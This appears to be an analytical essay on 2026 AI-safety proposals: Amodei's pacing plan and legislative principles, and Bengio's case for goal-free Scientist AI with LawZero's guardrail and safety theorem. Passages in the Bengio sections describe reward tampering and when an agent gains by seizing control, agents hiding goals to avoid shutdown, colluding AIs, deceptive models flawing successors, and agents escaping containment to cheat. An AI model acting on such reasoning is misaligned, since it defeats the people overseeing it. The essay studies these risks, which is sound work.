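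By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
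2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

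Amodei thinks a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The usual objection to a slowdown is that nobody knows what to do with the extra time, and he thinks this was a good objection then. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models have these abilities, so researchers can study them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public time to debate how to use the technology.

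Bostrom's advice to pause once AGI exists rests on similar reasoning, but Amodei thinks it is already time to slow down. His answer also partly addresses the problem in Pachocki's essay, since safety researchers would have plenty to do even if the next models arrived late.

It is less clear where the year or two would come from. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. If that lead is only months, the first two steps cannot provide the time he wants. Democracies would need to lengthen their lead or get China to slow down too.

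### The other laboratories' response

The heads of three rival laboratories agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An hour after it appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Early in the afternoon, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the evening, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

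These were statements of agreement, and only Anthropic had committed to a step in the plan. Musk's record is a reason for caution, since he announced xAI within months of signing the 2023 letter.

### The five principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei published his sequel, which turned the plan into an outline for an American law. Stanton (2026) described the principles in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

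| Principle | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or put one to use internally, and they disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security; the government can block releases, internal use and training |
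| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access an employee has |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | The law prevents full RSI, possibly by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

The sequel differs most from the September essay in the power it would give the state. A government that can block internal use and training, as well as sales, can stop a laboratory from quietly using an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

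Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. It has started working with embedded evaluators. After training each model, it now waits 14 days before letting the model do research aimed at making future models more capable. It also put off training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

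The 14-day wait slows development only slightly at present. If a new generation of models takes six months, two weeks add at most 8%, and probably less, because people and older models keep working during the wait. The delay would matter much more if AI cut the time between generations to a few weeks. The wait would therefore mainly slow a runaway loop, and would hardly affect the pace of progress that alarmed Amodei over the summer.

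### Whether people who fear the technology should build it

A few days before the September essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years.

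In Jones's model, economic growth alone does not justify a risk above 10% if well-being levels off as people get richer. In Bostrom's model, at the real death rate, a risk that high justifies waiting a year for safety work. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure therefore has a good reason to want a slower pace, even if they care only about people now alive.

Anthropic researchers who fear the risk from AGI do not obviously have a reason to resign. A researcher may think that the risk is 10% and that it would be 11% without Anthropic. Staying would then be the careful choice, even if the work is frightening. This defence depends on the claim behind the race to the top, that Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk.

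Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully companies build AI, so he rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Pachocki's essay supports this doubt, because if no laboratory can reliably tell how a model will behave in new situations, none can know that it has made the risk very small.

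### Whether leading makes slowing harder

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is pushing others into two races at once, one towards superintelligence by building the strongest models and one towards better safety practices by setting an example. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade is a bad one. He adds that Anthropic does not need to lead in order to set an example, since Amodei himself concedes that a company can do so from behind.

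Amodei replies that a company further back has less influence. He also thinks that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose the benefits. But few of these critics are asking Anthropic to stop. A company could stay a few months behind the leader, publish the same safety research, and offer recruits the same practices. Amodei would have to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed, and he estimates neither in his essays.

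A law that limited every company's pace equally would ease this conflict, because Anthropic could stay in front without pushing the others to go faster. Until such a law exists, Anthropic has to choose how much of its lead to give up. Mowshowitz judges that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, though he won't grant as much to Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei would leave the AI industry to regulate itself. His main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines.

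Karpf also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while paying them the same would mean taking money from people with a stake in it. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron, than to bank supervision. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, is neither independent nor well staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

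Amodei has answered much of this. Even in September he wanted governments to require the other companies to accept embedded evaluators, so Karpf overstated Amodei's trust in the industry. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put everyone at risk. Under his principles, the government would test models and could block them. A legal right of access would stop a company from dismissing evaluators whose findings it disliked. That right alone would not close the gap in pay, and a regulator that hires from the same small pool of experts would face the same problem.

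### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its strongest firms, shapes the rules meant to control it. Karpf writes that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed it. Trent says the word "frontier" functions as a "moat", a barrier against competitors, and that talk of existential risk is Anthropic's real marketing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

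The charge has some merit. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that applies to everyone tends to keep the leader in the lead, and a large company can afford testing and paperwork that a small one cannot.

But some of Amodei's proposals would be strange in a plan for regulatory capture. An industry that wants weak rules usually asks Congress for one federal law that overrides state laws. Amodei says federal law should be a floor and states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says AI companies should still be open to lawsuits when their carelessness causes harm, even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz, who criticizes Anthropic harshly elsewhere, strongly agrees with both points.

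Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next training run and letting evaluators in before any law required it. OpenAI can cite the work it paused and the share sale it postponed. Both companies gave something up by taking these steps, but much less than the year or two of extra time that Amodei says the world needs.

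## Bengio's case against building human-like agents

Yoshua Bengio thinks the laboratories are building the wrong kind of system, so a slower pace alone would not satisfy him. Amodei and Pachocki want more time to align their agents, but Bengio would rather nobody built superintelligent agents until somebody knows how to make them safe by design. He helped invent the technology he now criticizes, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of his argument.

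### How he changed his mind

In 2019 Bengio thought the *Terminator* scenario was ridiculous. He already knew the more serious arguments about losing control of AI, from his reading and from a student, David Krueger, who worried about it a lot. He told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had been hiding behind the belief that the danger was far in the future. He was working to make AI smarter, and he wanted to feel good about his work.

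ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that belief hard to keep. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio recalled thinking that his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He hoped someone would reassure him and talked to people who thought all would be well, but they did not convince him. He said in Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025) that the change was "very painful" because he had always thought of AI as a good thing. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI designs. According to Fortune (2025), he created it in response to evidence that frontier models were learning to deceive, hack and preserve themselves.

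Bengio suspects that many developers overlook the danger because of motivated cognition, as he once did. Wiblin objected that the other side could just as easily say people like Bengio have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that he had to answer his opponents' arguments one by one.

### Intention and capability

In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that an AI can harm people deliberately only if it has both the intention and the capability. An AI might kill somebody by mistake, but getting rid of humanity would take many actions, coordinated over a long time and perhaps across many AIs, so he thinks intention is the crucial danger.

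Bengio doubts that anyone will stop AI capability from growing. He cited a study by METR, an AI evaluator, which found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months for five years. That leaves intention as the condition scientists can do something about.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 essay, Bengio compares saying that an AI system wants something to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. He does not mean that the system is conscious. Reinforcement learning makes a system act as though it wants the things that earned it high scores, and he thinks this is enough to predict what it will do.

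### How training could produce unwanted goals

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. People wrote that text while pursuing goals, so a model that continues it well has to reproduce how people with goals behave. Depending on the prompt, it may write as a kind doctor or as a con artist. Bengio and colleagues expect that some of these personas would lie or disobey to survive if they were in the position of an AI. Imitation would not keep the model at a human level either, because it learns from almost everything people have written, and many copies of it can work in parallel and exchange information much faster than people can talk.

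Reinforcement learning can add goals that nobody chose. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing deadly disease could achieve it by killing every living thing. An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

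Bengio and colleagues worry especially about reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of whatever delivers its rewards. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. They cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, an agent that maximizes its long-term reward does best by seizing control of that number.

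Such an agent might behave well at first. Suppose it earns a reward on one step in ten by doing what people ask, but would earn one on every step if it controlled the computer. If it tries to take control and fails, people shut it down for good. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. If that chance is rising, the agent does better to cooperate and wait. If people are about to replace it, it loses nothing by trying.

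### Why a capable agent could become a competitor

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can achieve little once people turn it off. If it were weaker than people, it might hide its goals or make a deal with them. Bengio and colleagues think the deal would last only while neither side was sure it could win a fight. Similarly, two nuclear powers can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but the peace becomes fragile if one finds a way to win without being destroyed.

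Bengio and his coauthors compare superintelligent agents to an invasive species, because developers design these agents to do what people do now. Such agents could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to.

AIs that could achieve more by working together against people would have a reason to do so, which is a problem for Zuckerberg's hope that people with their own AIs would keep one another in check. If a billion personal assistants were copies of one model with the same hidden goal, they would give their owners much less protection than a billion independent assistants would.

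Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable to him. This standard is much stricter than the one in Bostrom's model, where launching superintelligence at once is the best choice when the risk is 5%. Bengio does not claim that disaster is certain or that anyone knows how likely it is.

### Intelligence without agency

Bengio wants to separate intelligence, which he sees as understanding the world, from agency, acting in the world to achieve goals. He and his colleagues argue that an AI needs three properties to be dangerous in the ways they describe.

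| Property | Meaning | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad intelligence | Being able to learn and reason about many subjects | A chess program, which tries to win but knows only chess |
| Affordances | Being able to act on the world | A person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but cannot move |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some outcomes to others | A weather model, which predicts rain without preferring sunshine |

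They think removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. But an AI with only narrow knowledge would be less useful, and one with no internet access could still influence the people who read its answers. So they concentrate on removing the AI's goals, though they would also limit what it can do.

Bengio and his colleagues define a goal as an arbitrary choice of one outcome over another. For example, a program trained only to give accurate probabilities that a patient's X-ray shows a tumour has no preference about the answer. Its developers would build in a preference if they gave tumours twice as much weight as healthy scans during training.

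In people, understanding and agency come together, because living things have to act to survive. Bengio and colleagues think researchers put both into machines because they took human intelligence as their model. But a machine can understand disease without having goals, just as a theory of the weather can be correct without having any. In his talk, Bengio said that if developers make AI in the image of people, "we build competitors". He compared today's models to actors, who learn to imitate people and please an audience. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who explains why people behave as they do without copying them.

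Companies want agents partly out of habit and partly, as Bengio acknowledges, because an AI that can plan over long periods can do more of the jobs people do now.

### Self-preservation and legal rights

People might also deliberately give AI a drive to survive. In September 2025, Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino warned in *Science* that people who believed an AI was conscious might grant it a right to survival, which could make it legally harder to shut down a dangerous system. They compare the problem to nuclear disarmament, which is hard even though nobody thinks the bombs have a right to exist (quoted in Meditations on Digital Minds, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*).

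The blog replies that withholding rights has risks too. A misaligned AI might be less likely to cooperate if it had no legal protection, and an AI that really was conscious could be seriously mistreated. It adds that a goal of self-preservation is not always dangerous, because most people want to go on living and few try to disable everyone who could kill them.

But the blog supports the two men's conclusion that developers should build AI more like a tool. Many signs of consciousness are tied to agency, so an AI with less agency would be less likely to have interests that people could violate. This is a good reason not to build AIs that might deserve rights, but it does not settle what people would owe such an AI if one already existed.

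### Whether imitation creates drives or only describes them

A model that predicts human text might learn what people want without wanting the same things, just as a novelist can describe a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this, and write that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed. It usually becomes goal-directed later, through reinforcement learning, or when someone gives it a goal in a prompt and acts on what it writes.

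The best reply is that a description of what a person would do can cause as much harm as a desire to do it, once software acts on the description. If a model writes the commands that a person desperate to avoid being replaced would write, and a program runs them, the effects are the same whether or not the model wanted to avoid being replaced.

This reply is more convincing for brief misbehaviour than for a long campaign against humanity. Bengio thinks a catastrophe would take coordinated action over a long time, and a persona that depends on the prompt may not last that long. People also write about honesty, duty and self-sacrifice, so imitation can teach a model decent as well as selfish behaviour. Pachocki hopes to build on those examples. Bengio and colleagues answer that developers cannot foresee every prompt, so they cannot be sure which persona will appear. That is a strong reason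 to distrust a model that imitates people, but the argument that a model would have a lasting drive to survive depends more on reinforcement learning.

### Whether strong performance must bring hidden goals

Some AI systems perform extremely well without any sign of hidden goals. For example, a program can predict protein structures far better than people can without needing to pursue goals in the world.

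Even reinforcement learning does not have to produce an AI that cares about reward. The proof about reward tampering applies to a perfect reward maximizer, but the agent in the video game learned to reach the end of the level, which had always earned a reward. An AI might likewise learn to be helpful and never care about the reward value in the computer's memory. An agent that did care might have little reason to rebel if it was already doing well. If it earned a reward on 95% of steps, trying to take control would make sense only with a better than 95% chance of success.

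Bengio can reply that it matters little which wrong goal an AI learns, because staying switched on would help with nearly all of them. He and his colleagues also expect small mistakes in a goal to do more damage as AI improves, because a more capable AI is better at finding ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Teaching to the test can similarly raise exam scores without raising ability. Bengio's September essay cites the incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those incidents are good evidence that present methods can produce dangerous behaviour in capable agents, but they do not show that every way of building a capable AI would.

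### Why he became more optimistic in 2026

In January 2026, Bengio said he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He now places his hope in Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without having goals.

Bengio told Wiblin in April that his optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. He had been trying to find conditions that would make an AI extremely unlikely to do something bad of its own accord. He had not yet published the mathematics, so outsiders had little way to judge how much confidence it deserved.

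By then he thought that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. He had come to see a way to prevent loss of control, but no technical design could stop people from misusing a safe AI.

Bengio is optimistic about what people could build, but he remains alarmed by what companies are building. In September he said humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions.

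### Whether people would build agents anyway

Even if a safe AI without goals existed, people could still build agents. A listener's comment on Wiblin's interview imagines a war between two armies with superintelligent AI. One army's AI tells soldiers where to aim, while the other's aims and fires by itself. The second army would have an obvious advantage. For the same reason, a company whose AI only gave advice might lose to a competitor staffed by agents.

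A system without goals would also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues admit that people could do this with their own design, so they also want safeguards and laws.

Bengio concedes that the world is "demanding and building" agents. He told Wiblin that he now hopes to build agents on top of an honest predictor, with the same mathematical guarantees as the predictor. If he succeeds, people could have safe agents, and his objection would apply only to agents that pick up uncontrolled goals from their training.

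Bengio and his colleagues also hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. This is plausible for a country that mainly wants new medicines, but less so for one that wants a military advantage. He therefore wants a treaty in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is that they stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they cannot trust. A deceptive AI could pretend to be aligned while putting hidden flaws into its successor.

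## Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without goals

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, wants to build a system called Scientist AI instead of human-like agents. A user would give it a statement, and it would return the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. An ordinary language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word, so they reflect what people tend to write rather than what is true.

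LawZero hopes scientists will use the system to form and judge hypotheses. It also wants the system to act as a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents are about to do and blocks anything too dangerous.

### The 2025 design

The design that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weights each by how well it explains the data. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then combines the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. It approximates this probability because an exact calculation can take far too long.

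Combining theories matters most when they disagree about danger. Suppose an AI agent wants to run a command on a power company's computers. Under the leading theory, which has a weight of 0.9, the command has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Under a rival theory with a weight of 0.1, it has a 20% chance. The overall chance of harm is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the command, even though the command is safe if the leading theory is right. A system that used only the leading theory would have allowed it.

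The guardrail's reliability depends on how accurately the system weights each theory. If the system gave the rival theory a weight of 0.04, the overall estimated chance of harm would be 0.9% and the command would go ahead. The system also needs theories about people, because the harm depends partly on how the company's engineers respond. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the 2025 design never defines how much of the world the model covers, and that a guardrail able to veto any harmful output would have to forecast human society as well as physics.

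### Separating facts from claims

*The Scientist AI*, a LawZero white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes three mechanisms meant to keep goals out of the system. The first is contextualization. Much of what people write is false or meant to persuade, and a model that imitates it learns to do the same.

LawZero would therefore rewrite the training data to record who made each claim, when and where, and the system would have to infer whether the claim was true. Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, for example, but the record that he made it would be true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results would enter the data as plain facts. If people flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI would learn that many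 people make it.

Suppose the system gives a new drug a 10% chance of working. The drug's maker would announce success 90% of the time whether or not the drug worked, so its announcement should not change the estimate. An independent trial would report success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it did not, so a reported success should raise the estimate to 67%.

Contextualization may also make the system less likely to copy bad behaviour. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

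### Training without feedback from consequences

An accurate predictor could still have a goal. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result. He could forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. A system rewarded for correct forecasts might similarly learn to cause the outcomes it predicts.

LawZero's second mechanism, consequence invariance, requires that no part of training depend on the effects of the system's answers. The system learns only from how well it explains a fixed set of data. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and also prevents developers from testing several versions on the public and keeping the one with the best results.

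The second restriction would be hard for a company to obey. Most companies improve their products by watching how users respond, and a company that dropped the versions its users disliked would be selecting for a system that pleases users.

To work as a guardrail, the system still has to understand consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, LawZero would ask it questions of the form "if you were to answer *q*, how likely would this event be?", for many values of *q*. The system would learn what each answer would cause without receiving any reward for causing it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers such questions accurately.

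### A generator checked by an estimator

A system that only returned probabilities could not suggest a hypothesis or explain its reasoning. LawZero's third mechanism divides the work between a generator, which proposes ideas and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates how likely they are to be true. The generator can be creative, and even misleading, because its ideas have no effect until the estimator approves them.

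The generator also makes the estimator's beliefs easier to inspect. When the data record that somebody made a claim, the generator must include the claim's truth as one possible explanation. This trains the estimator to judge whether claims are true rather than to predict what people will say. A user who asks for a probability can also see the statements behind it, and training penalizes the system if the probabilities of those statements are inconsistent.

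This does not guarantee that the system will output everything it has learned. A neural network may contain information that it never puts into words, and the generator can elicit only information that can be put into words.

### The formal safety argument

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random weights has no coherent goals, and that the ideal scientist it is meant to resemble has none either. The danger is that it picks up goals on the way from one to the other. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that this is unlikely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start with the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the training data *D*:

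*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *P*₀ is the reasoner's beliefs before it saw any data, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that statement *y* is true if *x* is true. The predictor, *Q*, is a neural network trained to approximate *P*. An honest predictor, in the sense used here, reports its estimate of *P* regardless of what effects the answer will have. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

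The designers then choose a harmful event, *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The guardrail compares the odds of *H* (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) when releasing an answer and when withholding it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of these odds by a set amount or more.

This differs from the flat 1% limit in the power company example. If the chance of harm was 0.1% without the command and 2.09% with it, the odds would rise about 21-fold, and the guardrail would probably block it. If the chance was already 2% without the command, the odds would rise by only 5%, and blocking it would achieve little. A rule about odds can be lenient when the risk is already high. For example, a guardrail that blocked any doubling of the odds would allow an action that raised the chance of disaster from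 20% to 30%.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a safety threshold, compared with a system that never answered anything. Bengio and his colleagues group all possible predictors into bands, so that those in each band are about equally far from *P* overall. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. The main theorem is

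Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most *C* × *R*, so the same limit applies to all the bands together. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues say that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice, but they expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

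But errors in a neural network are often not independent. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, *R* would be about 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training hardly penalized their errors. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the theorem is reassuring only if *R* is extremely small.

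| What the argument needs | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Training never rewards the effects of answers | A design rule, which outsiders would find hard to check by testing the system |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy (*R* is small) | An informal argument about coordination, not yet proved for any specific harm |
| Training does not make them much more common (*C* is small) | No reward points towards them, but accidental correlations could |
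| Nobody has rigged the data or the starting beliefs | An assumption |
| The ideal reasoner would itself be safe behind the guardrail | An assumption, to be checked for each use |

The last assumption matters because small increases in risk can compound. Suppose the guardrail releases 1,000 answers and each raises the odds of a disaster by 1%. If the effects multiply, the odds rise about 21,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs rather than by what would happen. If the data contained no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that ignored the hazard would count as safe.

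Even the formal definition of consequence invariance has a gap, because it still allows a predictor to steer toward some outcomes. The paper describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the predictor's forecasts can influence. If the predictor is consequence-invariant, any upward push it gives at +3 must be matched by a downward push at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from both points, which would take an upward push at each. But it could steer the number to zero by pushing down at +3 and up at −3.

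Bengio and his colleagues propose testing their argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it, because a search can miss rare cases.

### What LawZero has built and raised

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic extract from a book about Canadian innovation. So far, LawZero's published case for Scientist AI is mainly theoretical. The July paper describes what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales.

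LawZero's research page also lists an experiment on existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read one of several sentences, then asked them which sentence it was. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique developers have used in training that switches off parts of a network. This suggests that a model might be able to detect when it is in training. That is a reason to worry about today's models, but it does not show that Scientist AI would work.

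The cost of building LawZero's full system is also uncertain. According to Wiblin, Bengio thinks it could use almost all the data and techniques behind today's models and need not cost more than they do. But the safety argument assumes a predictor trained from scratch rather than adapted from an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate people. LawZero could adapt an existing model more cheaply as an experiment, but the theorem would not cover it.

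LawZero started with a reported US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but less than Meta earns from advertising in half a day. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada.

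### Turning the predictor into an agent

A simple loop could turn their predictor into an agent, so Bengio and his colleagues now propose to put any agency into a "scaffold" of ordinary computer code that calls the predictor and that people can read and audit. The scaffold could search the web or run a program, but its goals would be written in the code rather than hidden in a network's weights.

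This would make the goals easier to see, but it would not make them good. A scaffold searching for the plan most likely to raise a company's share price might find a harmful one that the guardrail missed because the designers had described the harmful event badly. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that a description of harm that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. An imperfect description can be enough for a predictor that is not searching for loopholes, but a scaffold that tried thousands of plans until one passed would be searching for them, even if nobody intended it to.

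The theorem does not cover such agents, though LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a current research direction.

### Competition from agents

Gwern Branwen's classic 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete systems that only answer questions. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also run experiments, choose what to learn next and adapt to the results, so it may become more intelligent as well as more useful.

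Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do much of this for the predictor by looking things up, running simulations and passing on the results, as long as it does so to make the current answer more accurate. But they would not let the predictor learn from rewards for its own actions, because the safety argument would then no longer apply. Today's agents owe much of their skill to this kind of training, so the restriction could make the system less capable. Nobody will know how much less until LawZero has a large working system to compare with today's agents.

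A guardrail only has to judge the actions of the agents it watches, so it does not have to outcompete them. Judging is often easier than inventing, just as checking a mathematical proof is easier than finding one. But it may be no easier when an agent proposes a new molecule and the guardrail has to predict its effects in the body. The guardrail would then need to understand biology about as well as the agent does.

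### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasts of inflation can change how people spend, and so change inflation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains why this is a problem for training predictors. The usual scoring rules reward honesty when a forecast has no effect on the outcome, but they also give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain. A predictor that can influence events can therefore score higher by making them more certain.

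For example, a bank might have a 30% chance of failing if the forecast is 30%, but a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%, because customers panic and withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate. If the predictor is penalized by squared error, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. A predictor trained on the results would therefore learn to forecast 95%, even though that forecast causes the bank run.

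Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive, since the predictor receives no reward for the effects of its forecasts. But the system still has to choose which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. In the 2026 design, the scaffold does this using explicit rules, such as publishing the one with the lower risk of harm. That rule would be sensible for the bank, but in an election, two accurate forecasts might favour different candidates, and whoever wrote the rule could influence the result.

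Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people know about it. If drivers avoid roads forecast to be busy and take roads forecast to be clear, either forecast will be wrong. The scaffold could then publish the forecast closest to accurate, or none at all.

### Honest answers for dangerous users

An honest predictor could reveal whether a poisoner's recipe would work. In LawZero's example, a user enters the steps for making a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would succeed. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

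Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking what other agents would do, because someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug and follow the answer. This rule would be hard to apply, because one of their examples of a useful question is whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, and the answer depends on what people would do.

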